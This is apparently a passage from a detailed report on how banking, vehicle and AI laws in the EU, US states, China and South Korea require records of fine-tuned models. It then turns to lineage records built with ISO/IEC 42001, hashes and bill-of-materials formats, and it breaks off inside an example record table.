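Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England, has applied its supervisory statement SS1/23 since May 2024 to banks that have permission to use their own models to calculate capital. These banks must identify and classify their models, keep an inventory, control development and changes, validate models independently and limit the harm from weak ones. The statement does not exclude generative AI, so it applies to a covered bank's generative AI tool if the tool meets the definition of a model.

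*Guideline E-23*, issued by Canada's federal supervisor of banks and insurers (OSFI), takes effect on 1 May 2027. Its definition of a model expressly includes AI and machine learning. Of the three regimes, Canada's calls most clearly for a record of changes. Under the guideline, institutions should update the inventory promptly when they modify a model, explain why the modification is necessary, and reconsider the model's risk rating if its substance or use has materially changed. They should also keep retired models in the inventory for a reasonable period.

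Some models update continuously, so there is no obvious point at which to approve a new version. Institutions asked OSFI how they could meet a duty to approve modifications to such models. In a letter published with the guideline, OSFI answered that they should set internal criteria for when a model has materially changed. For example, a lender might treat its model as changed once more than 2 per cent of a fixed set of past applicants would receive a different decision. The usefulness of this criterion depends on the threshold, which the lender chooses.

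Banks need prior approval for some changes to one class of models, those that determine how much capital the bank must hold. An EU regulation of 2014 required permission for a change to a credit-risk model that reduced the bank's risk-weighted exposures by at least 1.5 per cent overall, or by at least 15 per cent within the area that the model covers. Supervisors require approval because a small change can let a bank hold less capital. The thresholds measure a change's effect on the model's output, unlike the AI Act's one-third test, which measures training compute.

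### Whether the supplier's fine-tuning history must reach the bank

Suppose a bank licenses a model that reads small companies' accounts and estimates how likely each company is to default. The vendor built it by fine-tuning an open-weight model, and fine-tunes it again every quarter. The bank's model inventory may list only the vendor's name and "version 4".

The US guidance recognises that a vendor may withhold its code, data and methods. The Federal Reserve still considers it sound practice for a bank to understand the vendor model's design and development data, and to check its results over time. A bank that customises the model should document, justify and evaluate the adjustments. Its records should therefore cover its own fine-tuning and whatever it can find out about the vendor's earlier fine-tuning.

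Under SS1/23, a British bank should satisfy itself that a vendor has validated its model to the bank's own internal standard. Canada's guideline comes closest to covering a model's fine-tuning history. OSFI expects data for model development to have documented lineage and provenance, and an institution's risk framework to cover models and data from vendors. A Canadian bank could reasonably read this as including the vendor's fine-tuning data. But supervisors address these expectations to banks, so a vendor has no duty to provide the information unless its contract requires it. Torys' *OSFI updates and expands scope of Guideline E-23* (2025) warns that many AI vendors may not yet have the governance, validation and reporting abilities that banks will need from them.

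A large bank can probably insist on notice of every change to the weights, a fingerprint of the new file and a description of the added data. A small bank probably can't, but it can keep several thousand past loan applications and run them through the vendor's model each month. This would reveal a change in the model's behaviour, even an unannounced one, but not its cause.

A record does not ensure that anyone acts on it. In January 2012, when SR 11-7 was already in force, JPMorgan Chase changed the model that measured risk in a large portfolio of credit derivatives, and the reported risk fell by about half. A US Senate subcommittee found in 2013 that the bank had told the OCC about the change and that the OCC had not questioned it. The portfolio later lost more than $6 billion, and the bank's own inquiry found spreadsheet errors in the new model.

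### Vehicles and the software identification number

In the EU, Japan and many other countries, an authority must approve a type of vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it. Steering, braking and other systems each have their own technical regulation. UN Regulation No. 156 covers the manufacturer's later software updates and has applied to all new vehicles in the EU since July 2024.

The manufacturer first needs a certificate for its software update management system, the procedures it uses to assess, record and deliver updates. The certificate lasts up to three years. The manufacturer then assigns each approved system an RX software identification number (RXSWIN), where X is the number of the technical regulation. For example, steering software has an R79SWIN because Regulation No. 79 covers steering.

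The number represents a set of software versions, often spread over several control units. For each number, the manufacturer keeps a register of every relevant program, its version and its integrity data, such as a cryptographic hash. Inspectors must be able to read the number through a standard interface on the vehicle. If the manufacturer does not store the number in the vehicle, it must declare to the authority the software versions and their link to the approvals, and keep this declaration current.

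Take a carmaker that retrains the neural network with which a camera finds lane markings. The network helps to steer the car, so it belongs to the software behind the R79SWIN. The update goes through these steps:

1. The carmaker gives the new software a unique version and computes its hash.
2. It looks up which other systems depend on the camera, and checks for effects on them.
3. It assesses whether the update affects any approved system, changes a value in the approval documents, or adds a function that was absent at approval. It records the answer and the reasons.
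4. If the approval is affected, it applies to the authority for an extension or a new approval, and assigns a new R79SWIN.
5. It identifies the vehicles that should receive the update and confirms that their present hardware and software are compatible with it.
6. It informs the owners and installs the update, with a way to restore the old version or put the car in a safe state if installation fails.
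7. It enters the configuration before and after the update in the register.

The outcome depends on step 3:

| Update | Authority's approval | R79SWIN | Register |
|---|---|---|---|
| New colours on the music screen | Not needed | Unchanged | No steering entry, but the carmaker still documents the update |
| Retrained lane detection, with steering still as approved | Not needed | Unchanged | New version and hash |
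| Lane keeping now works at higher speeds than the approval covers | Needed before release | New number | New version and hash under the new number |

The middle row matters most for fine-tuning. An inspector who plugs in a reader sees the same number before and after the retraining, because the number changes only when the update leads to an extension or a new approval. To detect the new weights, the inspector would have to compare the hash of the installed file with the register.

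The register shows exactly what a product contains better than most AI documentation does, but it doesn't record how the carmaker produced the software. It would show that camera version 3.2 followed 3.1, but not what driving footage or base model was used, or how many training runs there were. A carmaker that bought the network from a supplier could complete the entry without knowing any of these.

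The approval authority learns of changes from the carmaker's applications, reviews of its management system, and checks on vehicles, all of which start from the carmaker's own assessment. The Volkswagen emissions scandal of 2015, which predates the regulation, is a reason for caution. Volkswagen's engine software reduced emissions during official tests but not in ordinary driving, and researchers noticed only when they measured exhaust on the road. A list of correct hashes would not have exposed the software, because the cars contained exactly what Volkswagen had installed.

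### Comparing the three approaches

| | FDA change plan | Bank model-risk guidance | UN Regulation No. 156 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company records | Planned changes, test protocol, data, results and version history | Inventory, validation and, in Canada, each modification | Software versions, hashes, affected approvals and target vehicles |
| Who decides that a change needs approval | The manufacturer, against a plan that the FDA has reviewed | The bank, except for capital models | The manufacturer, under procedures that an authority has certified |
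| How the regulator finds out | Later submissions, inspections, complaints | Examinations | Applications, audits, reading the number in the vehicle |
| What it can easily miss | A wrong letter to file, or discarded training runs | An unlisted model, or a vendor's silent update | A retraining that the manufacturer wrongly considers irrelevant |

No public study appears to measure how many unapproved changes any of these systems catches. Warning letters and trading losses show at most how many changes were detected, so nobody knows how many were missed. An authority could estimate this by comparing the software installed on a random sample of devices or cars with the manufacturers' records and publishing the share with unexplained differences. This would be easiest under Regulation No. 156, because the hashes already exist. The check is harder for a bank that uses a vendor's model over the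 internet, because the bank never holds the file.

The FDA's approach gives the most assurance about a retrained model's quality, because an outside reviewer has examined the tests before the manufacturer knows the results. It also requires a regulator with enough specialists to read every plan, and it suits products whose changes are fairly predictable. Replacing the base model would rarely qualify as a planned change under either the FDA's approach or the AI Act. Bank guidance can handle such a replacement because it concerns how a bank controls its models rather than a fixed product, but almost nothing in the United States now compels a bank to follow it.

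## Disclosure of modified models under American and Asian AI laws

The rules for devices, bank models and vehicles do not cover most products built on fine-tuned models, including the applicant-ranking tool. In the United States, the general rules for such products come from the states. Congress has passed no general AI law, and the frontier-AI bills pending in December 2026 concern the most advanced models, so they would probably cover a modified model only if it were itself a frontier model.

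California, New York, Colorado, China and South Korea have no common test for when a modified model requires disclosure, so the same fine-tune can require a public notice in one jurisdiction and no disclosure in another.

### California's notices about training data

Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI systems to post documentation of their training data on their websites. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024), defines a developer as anyone who designs, codes, produces or "substantially modifies" such a system for use by the public. A substantial modification is a new version, release or update that materially changes the system's functionality or performance, "including the results of retraining or fine tuning". In *I Build Generative AI Technology* (2024), the law firm Foley & Lardner interprets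 this as covering a company that fine-tunes someone else's model.

California sets no minimum amount of computation, so the applicant-ranking company's run can be enough there even though it is far too small to meet the EU's one-third test.

Whether every fine-tune requires a new notice is less clear. On the most natural reading, fine-tuning is one example of an update that materially changes performance, so a quarterly retraining that barely changes the results would not require one. A company relying on that reading should keep test results from before and after the retraining, though revising the notice is probably less work.

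The notice must cover twelve items, and the developer must post it before each release. For the ranking tool, the company might state that it used about 200,000 past applications, labelled with employers' hiring decisions and licensed from those employers. It would also have to disclose that the data contain personal information, when the employers collected them, how the company cleaned them, when it first used them, and whether it used synthetic data. The company can give numbers as general ranges.

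The twelve items do not include the base model's name, the training method, the computation or the order of steps. The notice covers data used "by the developer", which suggests that a modifier documents only its own data, but the statute also refers more broadly to datasets used in the system's development. Modifiers often know little about the original training data. A company can reduce the uncertainty by naming the base model and linking to the original developer's notice, although the statute does not expressly require either.

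Whether the statute covers the ranking tool is uncertain for two reasons. First, a system is generative if it *can* produce text or other synthetic content. The 70-billion-parameter model can, but the company may have limited the tool to returning scores. Second, the company sells to employers, not consumers. Employers probably still count as "members of the public", because the statute excludes only a developer's affiliates and hospital medical staff from that term.

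Mondaq's *California's AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* points out that the law has no compliance mechanism, no trade secret protection and no definition of the "high-level" summary it requires. The later wording, in AGORA's *California AB-1170, SEC. 35 (Generative AI Training Data Documentation 2025)* (2025), keeps the same twelve items.

xAI is challenging the law in court. A federal judge refused to suspend it, and xAI argued its appeal on 18 November 2026. The appeals court had not published a decision ten days later, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation, filed a brief arguing that the public needs more transparency about AI systems (*xAI v. Bonta*, 2026).

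### Adding up computation in California and New York

California's SB 53, also in force since January 2026, concerns catastrophic risks from "frontier models", meaning broadly capable models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Under the enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), this total includes operations from the original training run and from any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or similarly important changes the developer later makes to "a preceding foundation model".

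A company that retrains its own model can simply add the operations from each round of training. If it used 9 × 10²⁵ operations at first and 2 × 10²⁵ later, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the model becomes a frontier model.

The difficult case is a company that fine-tunes another developer's model. According to Curl (2025), in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, the statute seems to count the base model's computation too. On that reading, a company that adds 2 × 10²⁴ operations, or about 2 per cent, to an open-weight model trained with 9.9 × 10²⁵ has made a frontier model. The run would fall below the EU's one-third threshold.

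Part of the text suggests that the base model's computation does not count toward an outside modifier's total. It defines a "frontier developer" as a person who "has used, or intends to use" the required computation to train the model, and an outside modifier has used only its own share. The choice of reading would greatly affect companies such as Airbnb, which relies heavily on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models. Curl notes that if the base model's computation counts, Airbnb might become a frontier developer by fine-tuning a sufficiently large Qwen model for customer service. But if it does not count, application developers such as Cursor could offer models near the frontier with little oversight.

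The cumulative reading also requires knowing how much computation went into the original model, which modifiers may be unable to find out. Curl reports that Alibaba did not disclose this for Qwen, so neither a modifier nor a regulator could calculate the total. The EU guidelines provide a fixed threshold for such cases, but SB 53 does not.

Curl proposes counting cumulative computation but covering only companies with a substantial AI development business. He expects California's Department of Technology to make the change, but the act only lets the department recommend new definitions, once a year starting by 1 January 2027, so legislators would have to adopt them. The department must consider whether outsiders can verify that a model is covered, which would be a good reason to address undisclosed base-model computation.

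An earlier California bill, SB 1047, set a separate fine-tuning threshold of 3 × 10²⁵ operations, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The governor vetoed the bill in 2024. A threshold like this would have spared modifiers like Airbnb, whose fine-tuning runs are probably far smaller.

SB 53 requires a frontier developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a "substantially modified" version of a frontier model. The report must include seven items: the developer's website, a contact mechanism, the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. These items do not include the original model or the data and method used to modify it. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments.

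The act does not define "substantially modified". Large developers must explain, in a published safety framework, how they decide when a modification is big enough to report. They face penalties of up to $1 million per violation if they break their own framework, which gives them a reason to set a lenient threshold, though outsiders can read and criticise it. Smaller frontier developers must also publish the basic report, but the act's civil penalties apply only to large developers.

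*More on SB 53*, a post in the newsletter Out of Control, objected that the bill appeared to make original developers responsible for outsiders' modifications, and proposed a sentence excluding those modifications. The enacted text has no such sentence, but it ties the report to "deploying" the modified version, so the sensible reading is that a developer reports only the versions it releases itself.

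New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 and signed an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Under the first version, a model distilled from a frontier model also counted as a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million in computation, as Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) explains. The amendment removed that clause, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

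If a company spent $20 million and 10²⁵ operations training a student model on a frontier model's answers, the original act would have covered the student regardless of its total computation. The amended act would not, and neither would SB 53. Curl warns that a developer could exploit this gap by training a large teacher and releasing only a smaller student with similar abilities. He suggests counting the teacher's computation but concedes that it may be hard to trace.

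The amended text in New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) has the same cumulative definition and seven-item report as California's. Large frontier developers must also file a disclosure statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services and renew it every two years, or earlier if the model changes owner or the information changes materially. The statement covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, so retraining a model would not by itself require a new one. The office can consider further reporting requirements, which would let it ask for lineage without new legislation.

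When the governor first signed the act, she issued a statement that addressed incidents involving a model modified by an unaffiliated third party. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes the statement as allowing the original developer to describe the limits of its knowledge in its incident report. The amended act doesn't include this allowance, but a large developer can still argue that someone else was responsible for the harm.

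### Colorado's focus on use

Colorado's 2024 AI Act never took effect. The governor signed a narrower replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026. The replacement takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless another xAI lawsuit delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). It covers technology that materially influences decisions about people, expressly including job applicants, in areas such as employment, housing, lending and health care.

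Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* distinguishes two kinds of change. An "intentional and substantial modification" is a deliberate change that materially alters the system's intended, documented, advertised, configured or contracted use. A "material update" is a new version that the developer knows, or should know, is likely to materially affect the system's results in a way relevant to its intended use. Changes to model parameters are expressly included, while routine maintenance and minor bug fixes are not.

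If the company retrains its ranking tool and the scores shift noticeably, it has made a material update. If it adapts the tool to choose which employees to promote, it has probably made an intentional and substantial modification, even if it doesn't change the weights. In both cases it must notify every customer within a reasonable time. Public release notes are enough if the company tells each customer about them directly.

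The developer must keep version identifiers, changelogs and copies of its notices for at least three years after creating them. The changelog need not name the base model or describe the new training data, but customers are entitled to a description of the categories of training data, as far as the developer knows them.

Colorado's law also requires an employer that used the tool to tell a rejected applicant, within 30 days, what role the tool played and how to request more information, including the tool's name, developer and version number. An investigator could use the version number to find the right changelog entry. But the developer can discard a changelog entry from January 2027 in January 2030, whereas an employer that used that version for a decision in December 2029 must keep its records of the decision until December 2032.

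The statute is clearer than the EU guidelines about the original developer's position. If an unaffiliated company modifies a system so that its use changes, the original developer no longer counts as its developer. The statute still leaves a gap when a customer retrains a tool for the same use. For example, a retailer that retrains the tool on its own hiring data and keeps the result in-house does not count as a developer. The retailer must keep records showing that it complied with the law, but these "may include" a changelog and do not have to. It also need not tell the seller about the retraining.

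Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, usually after giving the company 60 days to correct a violation. The rules were still in draft in October 2026. In a letter for the US Chamber of Commerce, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) criticised the attorney general's promise to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" because it would not bind later decisions. California's privacy rules on automated decisions start on the same day, as Zweifel-Keegan (2026) notes in *A view from DC*, but they cover only businesses subject to the state's privacy law.

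### China's filing system

China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China and require providers to use data and foundation models from lawful sources. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, the provider must carry out a security assessment and file with the authorities. The Cyberspace Administration of China and its provincial offices run the process and publish lists of the services they have accepted.

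A company whose product directly calls a model that another company has already filed, for example through an interface, can follow a shorter process. It registers with the local office and must show users the filed model's name and filing number. This gives the public a record of the product's immediate parent model, which AB 2013 does not guarantee, but no information about data or method.

The shorter route requires using the filed model directly. A company that fine-tunes the model and runs its own version has different weights from those the authorities accepted, so it should expect to make a full filing of its own. TC260-003, a 2024 technical document from China's cybersecurity standards committee, calls for providers that build on another company's foundation model to choose a filed one and to repeat their security assessment after important updates. A service built on an unfiled model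 may therefore be unable to launch.

The ranking tool would probably not need a filing, because the company sells it to employers and it has little to do with public opinion. If a recruitment website used the same weights to build a careers chatbot open to anyone in China, it would probably have to file before launch.

### South Korea's exception for unchanged functions

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It divides AI businesses into those that develop AI and those that offer products or services using AI from a developer. If the AI is "high-impact", a category that includes AI used in hiring, both must manage its risks, arrange human oversight, be able to explain its results and main criteria as far as technically possible, and keep documents showing what they did. The enforcement decree requires them to keep these documents for five years.

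The decree deals with modified AI through an exception. A business that offers another company's AI is treated as having met these duties if the developer has already met them and the business has not significantly changed the AI's functions. The exception would not help the ranking company, because the developer of a general open-weight model is unlikely to have taken these measures for hiring. It could help a Korean reseller of the finished tool. If the reseller retrained the tool on Korean CVs, it would need before-and-after test results to rely on the exception, because it is debatable whether different scores from the same features amount to a significant change in function.

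The company keeps these documents and does not file them. It must also tell users in advance that the product uses high-impact AI, but it does not have to tell them that it fine-tuned the model. The government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

### The applicant-ranking tool under each law

The table assumes that the company sells the tool in all five jurisdictions.

| Law | Trigger | Record | Recipient | Deadline |
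|---|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 2013 | Fine-tuning that materially changes a generative system offered to the public; probably met | Twelve-item summary of training data | Anyone, on the company's website | Before release |
| California SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations; not met, since the total is about 6 per cent of that | None | None | None |
| New York RAISE Act | The same; not met | None | None | None |
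| Colorado SB 26-189 | Selling a tool that influences hiring, then each material update; met | Documentation, update notices, version identifiers, changelog | Employers that use the tool | From 1 January 2027; updates within a reasonable time |
| China's Interim Measures | A public service able to influence opinion; probably not met | None, unless the use changes | Cyberspace Administration, if the use changes | Before launch |
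| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Offering AI for hiring; met | Documents on risk, explanation and oversight | Kept by the company for the authorities | Kept for five years |

Only California would require the company to publish anything about its 100 million training tokens. An applicant in Denver could learn the tool's version number, but she would probably have to read the California notice to find out what data went into that version.

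The difference is greater for a public customer-service chatbot that a company makes by fine-tuning the same model on another 100 million tokens. In the EU, such a small change may not require anyone to update the model's documentation. Colorado's law does not cover the chatbot if the company does not use it in decisions about people and its terms of use forbid that use. South Korea requires a notice that the service uses generative AI, but does not require the company to describe the fine-tuning. Among the U.S. laws discussed here, only AB 2013 then requires the company to disclose the change.

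California's AB 2013 probably does not apply to a Colorado retailer that fine-tunes an open-weight model to rank its own job applicants, even if some of them are Californian, because the retailer does not offer the system to the public. Colorado's law does apply, because the retailer uses the system to make hiring decisions. The retailer must tell applicants about the tool and keep records for three years, and a rejected applicant who asks can learn which version ranked her.

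## Writing the record with ISO/IEC 42001 and machine-readable formats

A company that sells the applicant-ranking tool in the EU, California, Colorado and South Korea needs different facts about the same training run in each place. Writing one complete record and taking every disclosure from it is easier than keeping four files, which gradually become inconsistent. The AI Act lists the contents of a technical file but lets the company choose its procedures and file format. ISO/IEC 42001 is the best-known standard for the procedures. Several file formats are available, but each lacks a field for something the legal tests depend on.

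### What ISO/IEC 42001 certifies

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an "AI management system", meaning the policies, roles and procedures by which an organisation runs its work on AI. An outside body audits these and certifies the organisation, usually for three years with yearly follow-up audits. The certificate covers the activities the organisation has put within its scope, which may be a single product line. It does not certify any model, so a company can follow its procedures, release a poor model and remain certified.

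The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024) reproduces ISO/IEC 42001 without deviations. Clauses 4 to 10 apply to every organisation that claims to conform. Annex A adds 38 controls, and an organisation can omit some if it justifies doing so in a statement of applicability. Annex B gives guidance on each control under the same number, so the guidance for A.6.2.7 is in B.6.2.7. The US standards institute NIST uses the Annex B numbers when comparing the standard with its own risk framework, which can confuse anyone who copies references from one document to the other.

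These are the parts that affect a model's modification history:

| Clause or control | Subject | What the organisation does |
|---|---|---|
| 7.5.2, 7.5.3 | Documented information | Identifies, dates and approves documents; controls their versions and retention |
| 8.1 | Operational changes | Controls planned changes and reviews the consequences of unintended ones |
| 8.2, 8.4 | Reassessment | Repeats risk and impact assessments at planned intervals and for significant changes |
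| A.4.2 to A.4.5 | Resources | Documents data, tools (including models) and computing resources |
| A.5.2, A.5.3 | Impact assessment | Sets a process for it and keeps the results for a defined period |
| A.6.1.3 | Development process | Defines the process; the guidance includes change control and sign-offs |
| A.6.2.3 | Design documentation | Documents design choices, including the learning algorithm and how it trains and refines the model |
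| A.6.2.7 | Technical documentation | Decides what each kind of reader needs; the guidance includes changes to a system in operation |
| A.6.2.8 | Event logs | Keeps logs at least while the system is in use |
| A.7.3, A.7.5 | Data acquisition and provenance | Documents how it acquired and selected data, and sets a process for recording their origin and later changes |
| A.10.2, A.10.3 | Other parties and suppliers | Allocates responsibilities and checks what suppliers provide |

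Clause 8.1 fits retraining better than clause 6.3, "Planning of changes", which concerns changes to the management system itself, such as a new approval committee.

Suppose the company retrains the ranking tool in April. Under its change-control procedure, an engineer proposes the retraining and a manager approves it. The data team records where the new applications came from and how it cleaned them. The engineers test the retrained tool against criteria they set beforehand (control A.6.2.4), update the technical documentation and tell customers what changed. An auditor who visits in September would typically pick a few changes and look for the approvals, test results and customer notices, but would not normally repeat the tests.

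Under clause 8.2, the organisation repeats its risk assessment when significant changes "are proposed or occur". Under clause 8.4, it repeats its impact assessment, which covers effects on people and society, when such changes "are proposed to occur". If the supplier of a hosted model replaces it without notice, clause 8.2 clearly applies, but clause 8.4 arguably doesn't until the next planned date. Even so, it would be sensible to repeat both assessments.

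A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42005, gives guidance on the impact assessment. According to CMS's *ISO/IEC 42005:2025*, an organisation should reassess a system when its use, data or legal context changes significantly. The contents list of ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025) has separate entries for the models a system uses and for how their makers developed them, so the assessment is one place to cite the lineage record.

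### What the standard leaves open

None of the controls specifies what fields a lineage record must have. The base model falls under "tooling resources", where the guidance lists algorithm types and machine learning models alongside data-cleaning tools. The guidance on computing resources covers their location, processing capacity and environmental impact, but not the number of operations in a training run. It does not mention a parent model's version or a fingerprint of its files. One certified company could therefore write "fine-tuned open-weight language model, third quarter" while another kept everything in the worked record below, and both might pass their audits.

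The standard also does not define a "significant change" or a "material enhancement", and it has no test for when a changed system becomes a new one, so each organisation sets its own criteria. Organisations can set their own retention periods too, subject to legal requirements. A company that keeps all its records for only three years will therefore breach the AI Act's ten-year rule for high-risk technical files.

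The standard is deliberately loose because it is meant for organisations of any size in any sector. According to lecture slides on the life-cycle controls in the University of Edinburgh's *Implementation of 42001*, the controls "leave many details undefined", and standards become more prescriptive as their domain becomes more specialised. Lineage fields would suit a more specialised standard.

*Governance-as-Code* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) turns the AI Act's high-risk requirements into 43 pass-or-fail checks that run before and after each release. The checks divide a system's origins into three layers. For the base model, the software checks only that the original developer's public summary of training data exists in machine-readable form, because the company building on the model never controlled that data. For fine-tuning data, it requires the source of each sample, information about who labelled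 it and the quality filters applied. For documents that the system looks up while running, it requires a fingerprint of each version of the collection. A new adapter or a changed prompt triggers a re-evaluation.

Paul and Nandy tried the checks on two business systems. The checks found everything that an expert's manual audit had found, including three violations that could lead to penalties, with about 75 per cent less labour. Two systems are a small sample, but regardless of the result, the method helps because the release software writes the entry when the change happens, so nobody has to remember it months later.

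Their opening example is more debatable. When a credit advice chatbot's document index is rebuilt, its rate of false answers to questions in its field rises from 4 to 9 per cent. They conclude that this is not a substantial modification because the weights are unchanged. But the AI Act's definition applies to the whole system, and an error rate that more than doubles could well affect compliance with the accuracy requirement.

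### Why a certificate does not prove compliance with the AI Act

Under Article 40 of the AI Act, if a high-risk system conforms to a *harmonised* standard, authorities presume that it meets the requirements the standard covers, and a challenger has to show otherwise. According to the European Ombudsman, the Commission asks the European standards organisations to write such a standard, reviews the result and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

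CEN, the European standards committee, approved ISO/IEC 42001 in March 2026 as EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026, with the same text as ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023). National standards bodies must therefore adopt it, but approval does not create a presumption of conformity, which depends on the standard's reference in the Official Journal. When CEN and its electrotechnical counterpart CENELEC published EN 18286 four months later, CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) introduced that standard, not ISO/IEC 42001, as the first in support of the AI Act.

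ISO/IEC 42001 also differs in substance from the AI Act because it has management set the criteria for acceptable risk and approve the remaining risk. The AI Act's requirements for a hiring tool apply whether or not the company's management accepts the risk to applicants.

EN 18286 is closer to what the Act requires. It describes a quality management system for Article 17, under which providers of high-risk systems must have procedures for managing modifications and keeping records, among other things. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, CEN-CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July 2026, and it became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October, after Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274 appeared in the Official Journal. Drafts and older guides call it prEN 18286.

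The scope of the presumption is less certain. The European Commission's standardisation request describes it as applying to Articles 9 to 15, while EN 18286 addresses Article 17. Even if the presumption extends to Article 17, it would cover only the company's procedures. An authority could accept that the company manages changes properly and still find that version 1.1 of the ranking tool is inaccurate or that its file omits the base model.

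Logging has its own draft standard, ISO/IEC 24970. Adam Leon Smith reported in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that, when EN 18286 was out for comment, this draft had reached consensus but had not yet gone to a ballot. In July 2026, CEN-CENELEC still described logging as an area that the wider set of standards would support later. The ranking company would be unwise to wait for the standard, because a log that omits the model's fingerprint cannot be repaired afterwards.

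### Fingerprints and signatures

A fingerprint, or cryptographic hash, is a short string that a program calculates from a file. With the common SHA-256 method, it has 64 characters, however large the file. Changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different string, and in practice nobody can construct another file with the same hash. The weights of a 70-billion-parameter model take up about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, usually in dozens of files. The company therefore hashes each file, lists the hashes, and hashes the list to get one string that identifies the whole model.

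A hash can confirm a model's parent only if someone has named that parent, because two models that differ in one weight have hashes as different as those of unrelated models. Quantising the model or saving it in another format also changes the hash, so the record needs a hash for every converted copy.

The developer can also sign the list of hashes with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the holder of the private key signed the list and that no file has changed since. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released a tool for this in 2025. The tool can also link the signature to an account, such as a company's build system, and enter it in a public log, so the company doesn't have to guard a key for years. The signature contains no information about the parent model, training data or method unless the developer includes a record of them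 among the signed files.

### Formats for the record

An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the models, datasets and software used to make a product. The two main formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, began as ways to list the components of ordinary software. SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, added support for AI models and datasets in version 3.0, in 2024. CycloneDX, from the security organisation OWASP, has covered machine learning models since version 1.5, in 2023.

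SPDX lists the base model, the fine-tuned model and the dataset as separate entries. Labelled links record that the fine-tuned model is a "descendant of" the base model and was "trained on" the dataset. CycloneDX gives each component a "pedigree" that lists its ancestors, and has a built-in model card for the learning approach, architecture, datasets and performance. Both can record the energy used in fine-tuning, but neither SPDX 3.0 nor CycloneDX 1.6 has a standard field for the number of operations, which the one-third test uses, so a company has to add its own. Energy is a poor substitute because the same training run uses different amounts on different chips.

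On Hugging Face, developers write a short block of metadata at the top of a model's description page. One line names the base model, or several for a merged model, and another can classify the relation as a fine-tune, adapter, merge or quantised copy. The site builds its family trees from these lines, which makes them the most visible lineage records. But the base-model line gives a name without a version, and the relation line has no category for the teacher of a distilled model.

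C2PA is an industry coalition best known for Content Credentials, which are signed labels that show where a photograph or video came from. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* extends these labels to models. A fine-tuned model has two "ingredients", the base model and the fine-tuning dataset, each with an address and a hash. If the developer releases intermediate checkpoints, each one should list the previous checkpoint and its training data as ingredients, so that later versions can be traced back to a shared point.

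Adapters are difficult to record in C2PA too. A developer can describe a model running with a LoRA adapter as a fine-tuned model, which relies on the reader knowing that an adapter can't work alone, or as a group of two models, which is more explicit but lists the base model twice. C2PA has not yet given guidance on representing groups of models, so the fine-tuned description is safer for now.

| Format | Parents | Data | Method | Compute |
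|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPDX 3.0 | Labelled link to the parent, with hash | Separate dataset entries | Free text and training settings | Energy only |
| CycloneDX 1.6 | List of ancestors, with hashes | Datasets in the model card | Learning approach; optional description of the steps | Energy only |
| Hugging Face metadata | Names, without versions | Names | Type of relation | Emissions and hardware, optional; no operations |
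| Signature on model files | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Content Credentials | Base model as ingredient, with hash | Dataset as ingredient, with hash | Linked documents | No set field |

The formats work best in combination. C2PA points out that files in SPDX 2.3, an older version, are unsigned, so an attacker could change both a component and the checksum listed for it. It suggests protecting the SPDX file with a Content Credential. For the ranking tool, a bill of materials in either format would do, provided the company signs it along with the weights. SPDX suits a company that reuses the same datasets across many models, since each dataset is an entry of its own. CycloneDX is a little simpler for a single line of versions. A shortened entry looks like this:

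```json
{
  "type": "machine-learning-model",
  "name": "applicant-ranker",
  "version": "1.0",
  "hashes": [{ "alg": "SHA-256", "content": "a41f...07c2" }],
  "pedigree": {
    "ancestors": [{
      "type": "machine-learning-model",
      "name": "open-model-70b",
      "version": "2.1",
      "hashes": [{ "alg": "SHA-256", "content": "5d73...e18b" }]
    }]
  },
  "properties": [
    { "name": "lineage:finetuning-flop", "value": "1.26e20" },
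    { "name": "lineage:base-model-flop", "value": "6.3e24" },
    { "name": "lineage:decision-record", "value": "LR-001" }
  ]
}
```

The company added the last three lines itself. Another company's software will keep them but won't be able to interpret them, so the legal reasoning belongs in a document that people can read, with a link to it in the bill of materials.

### A complete record for the applicant-ranking tool

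Suppose the company first sells the tool on 10 January 2028, just after the EU's high-risk rules start to apply. The names, dates, hashes and test results below are invented, and the computation comes from the running example. The last column lists the legal test or duty that each entry serves.

| Field | Entry | What it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Record | LR-001, closed 6 December 2027; keep until at least 10 January 2038 | ISO/IEC 42001 clause 7.5; the Act's ten-year rule |
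| Model | Applicant Ranker 1.0, hash a41f…07c2 (the files customers use) | Link to event logs; version identifier in Colorado |
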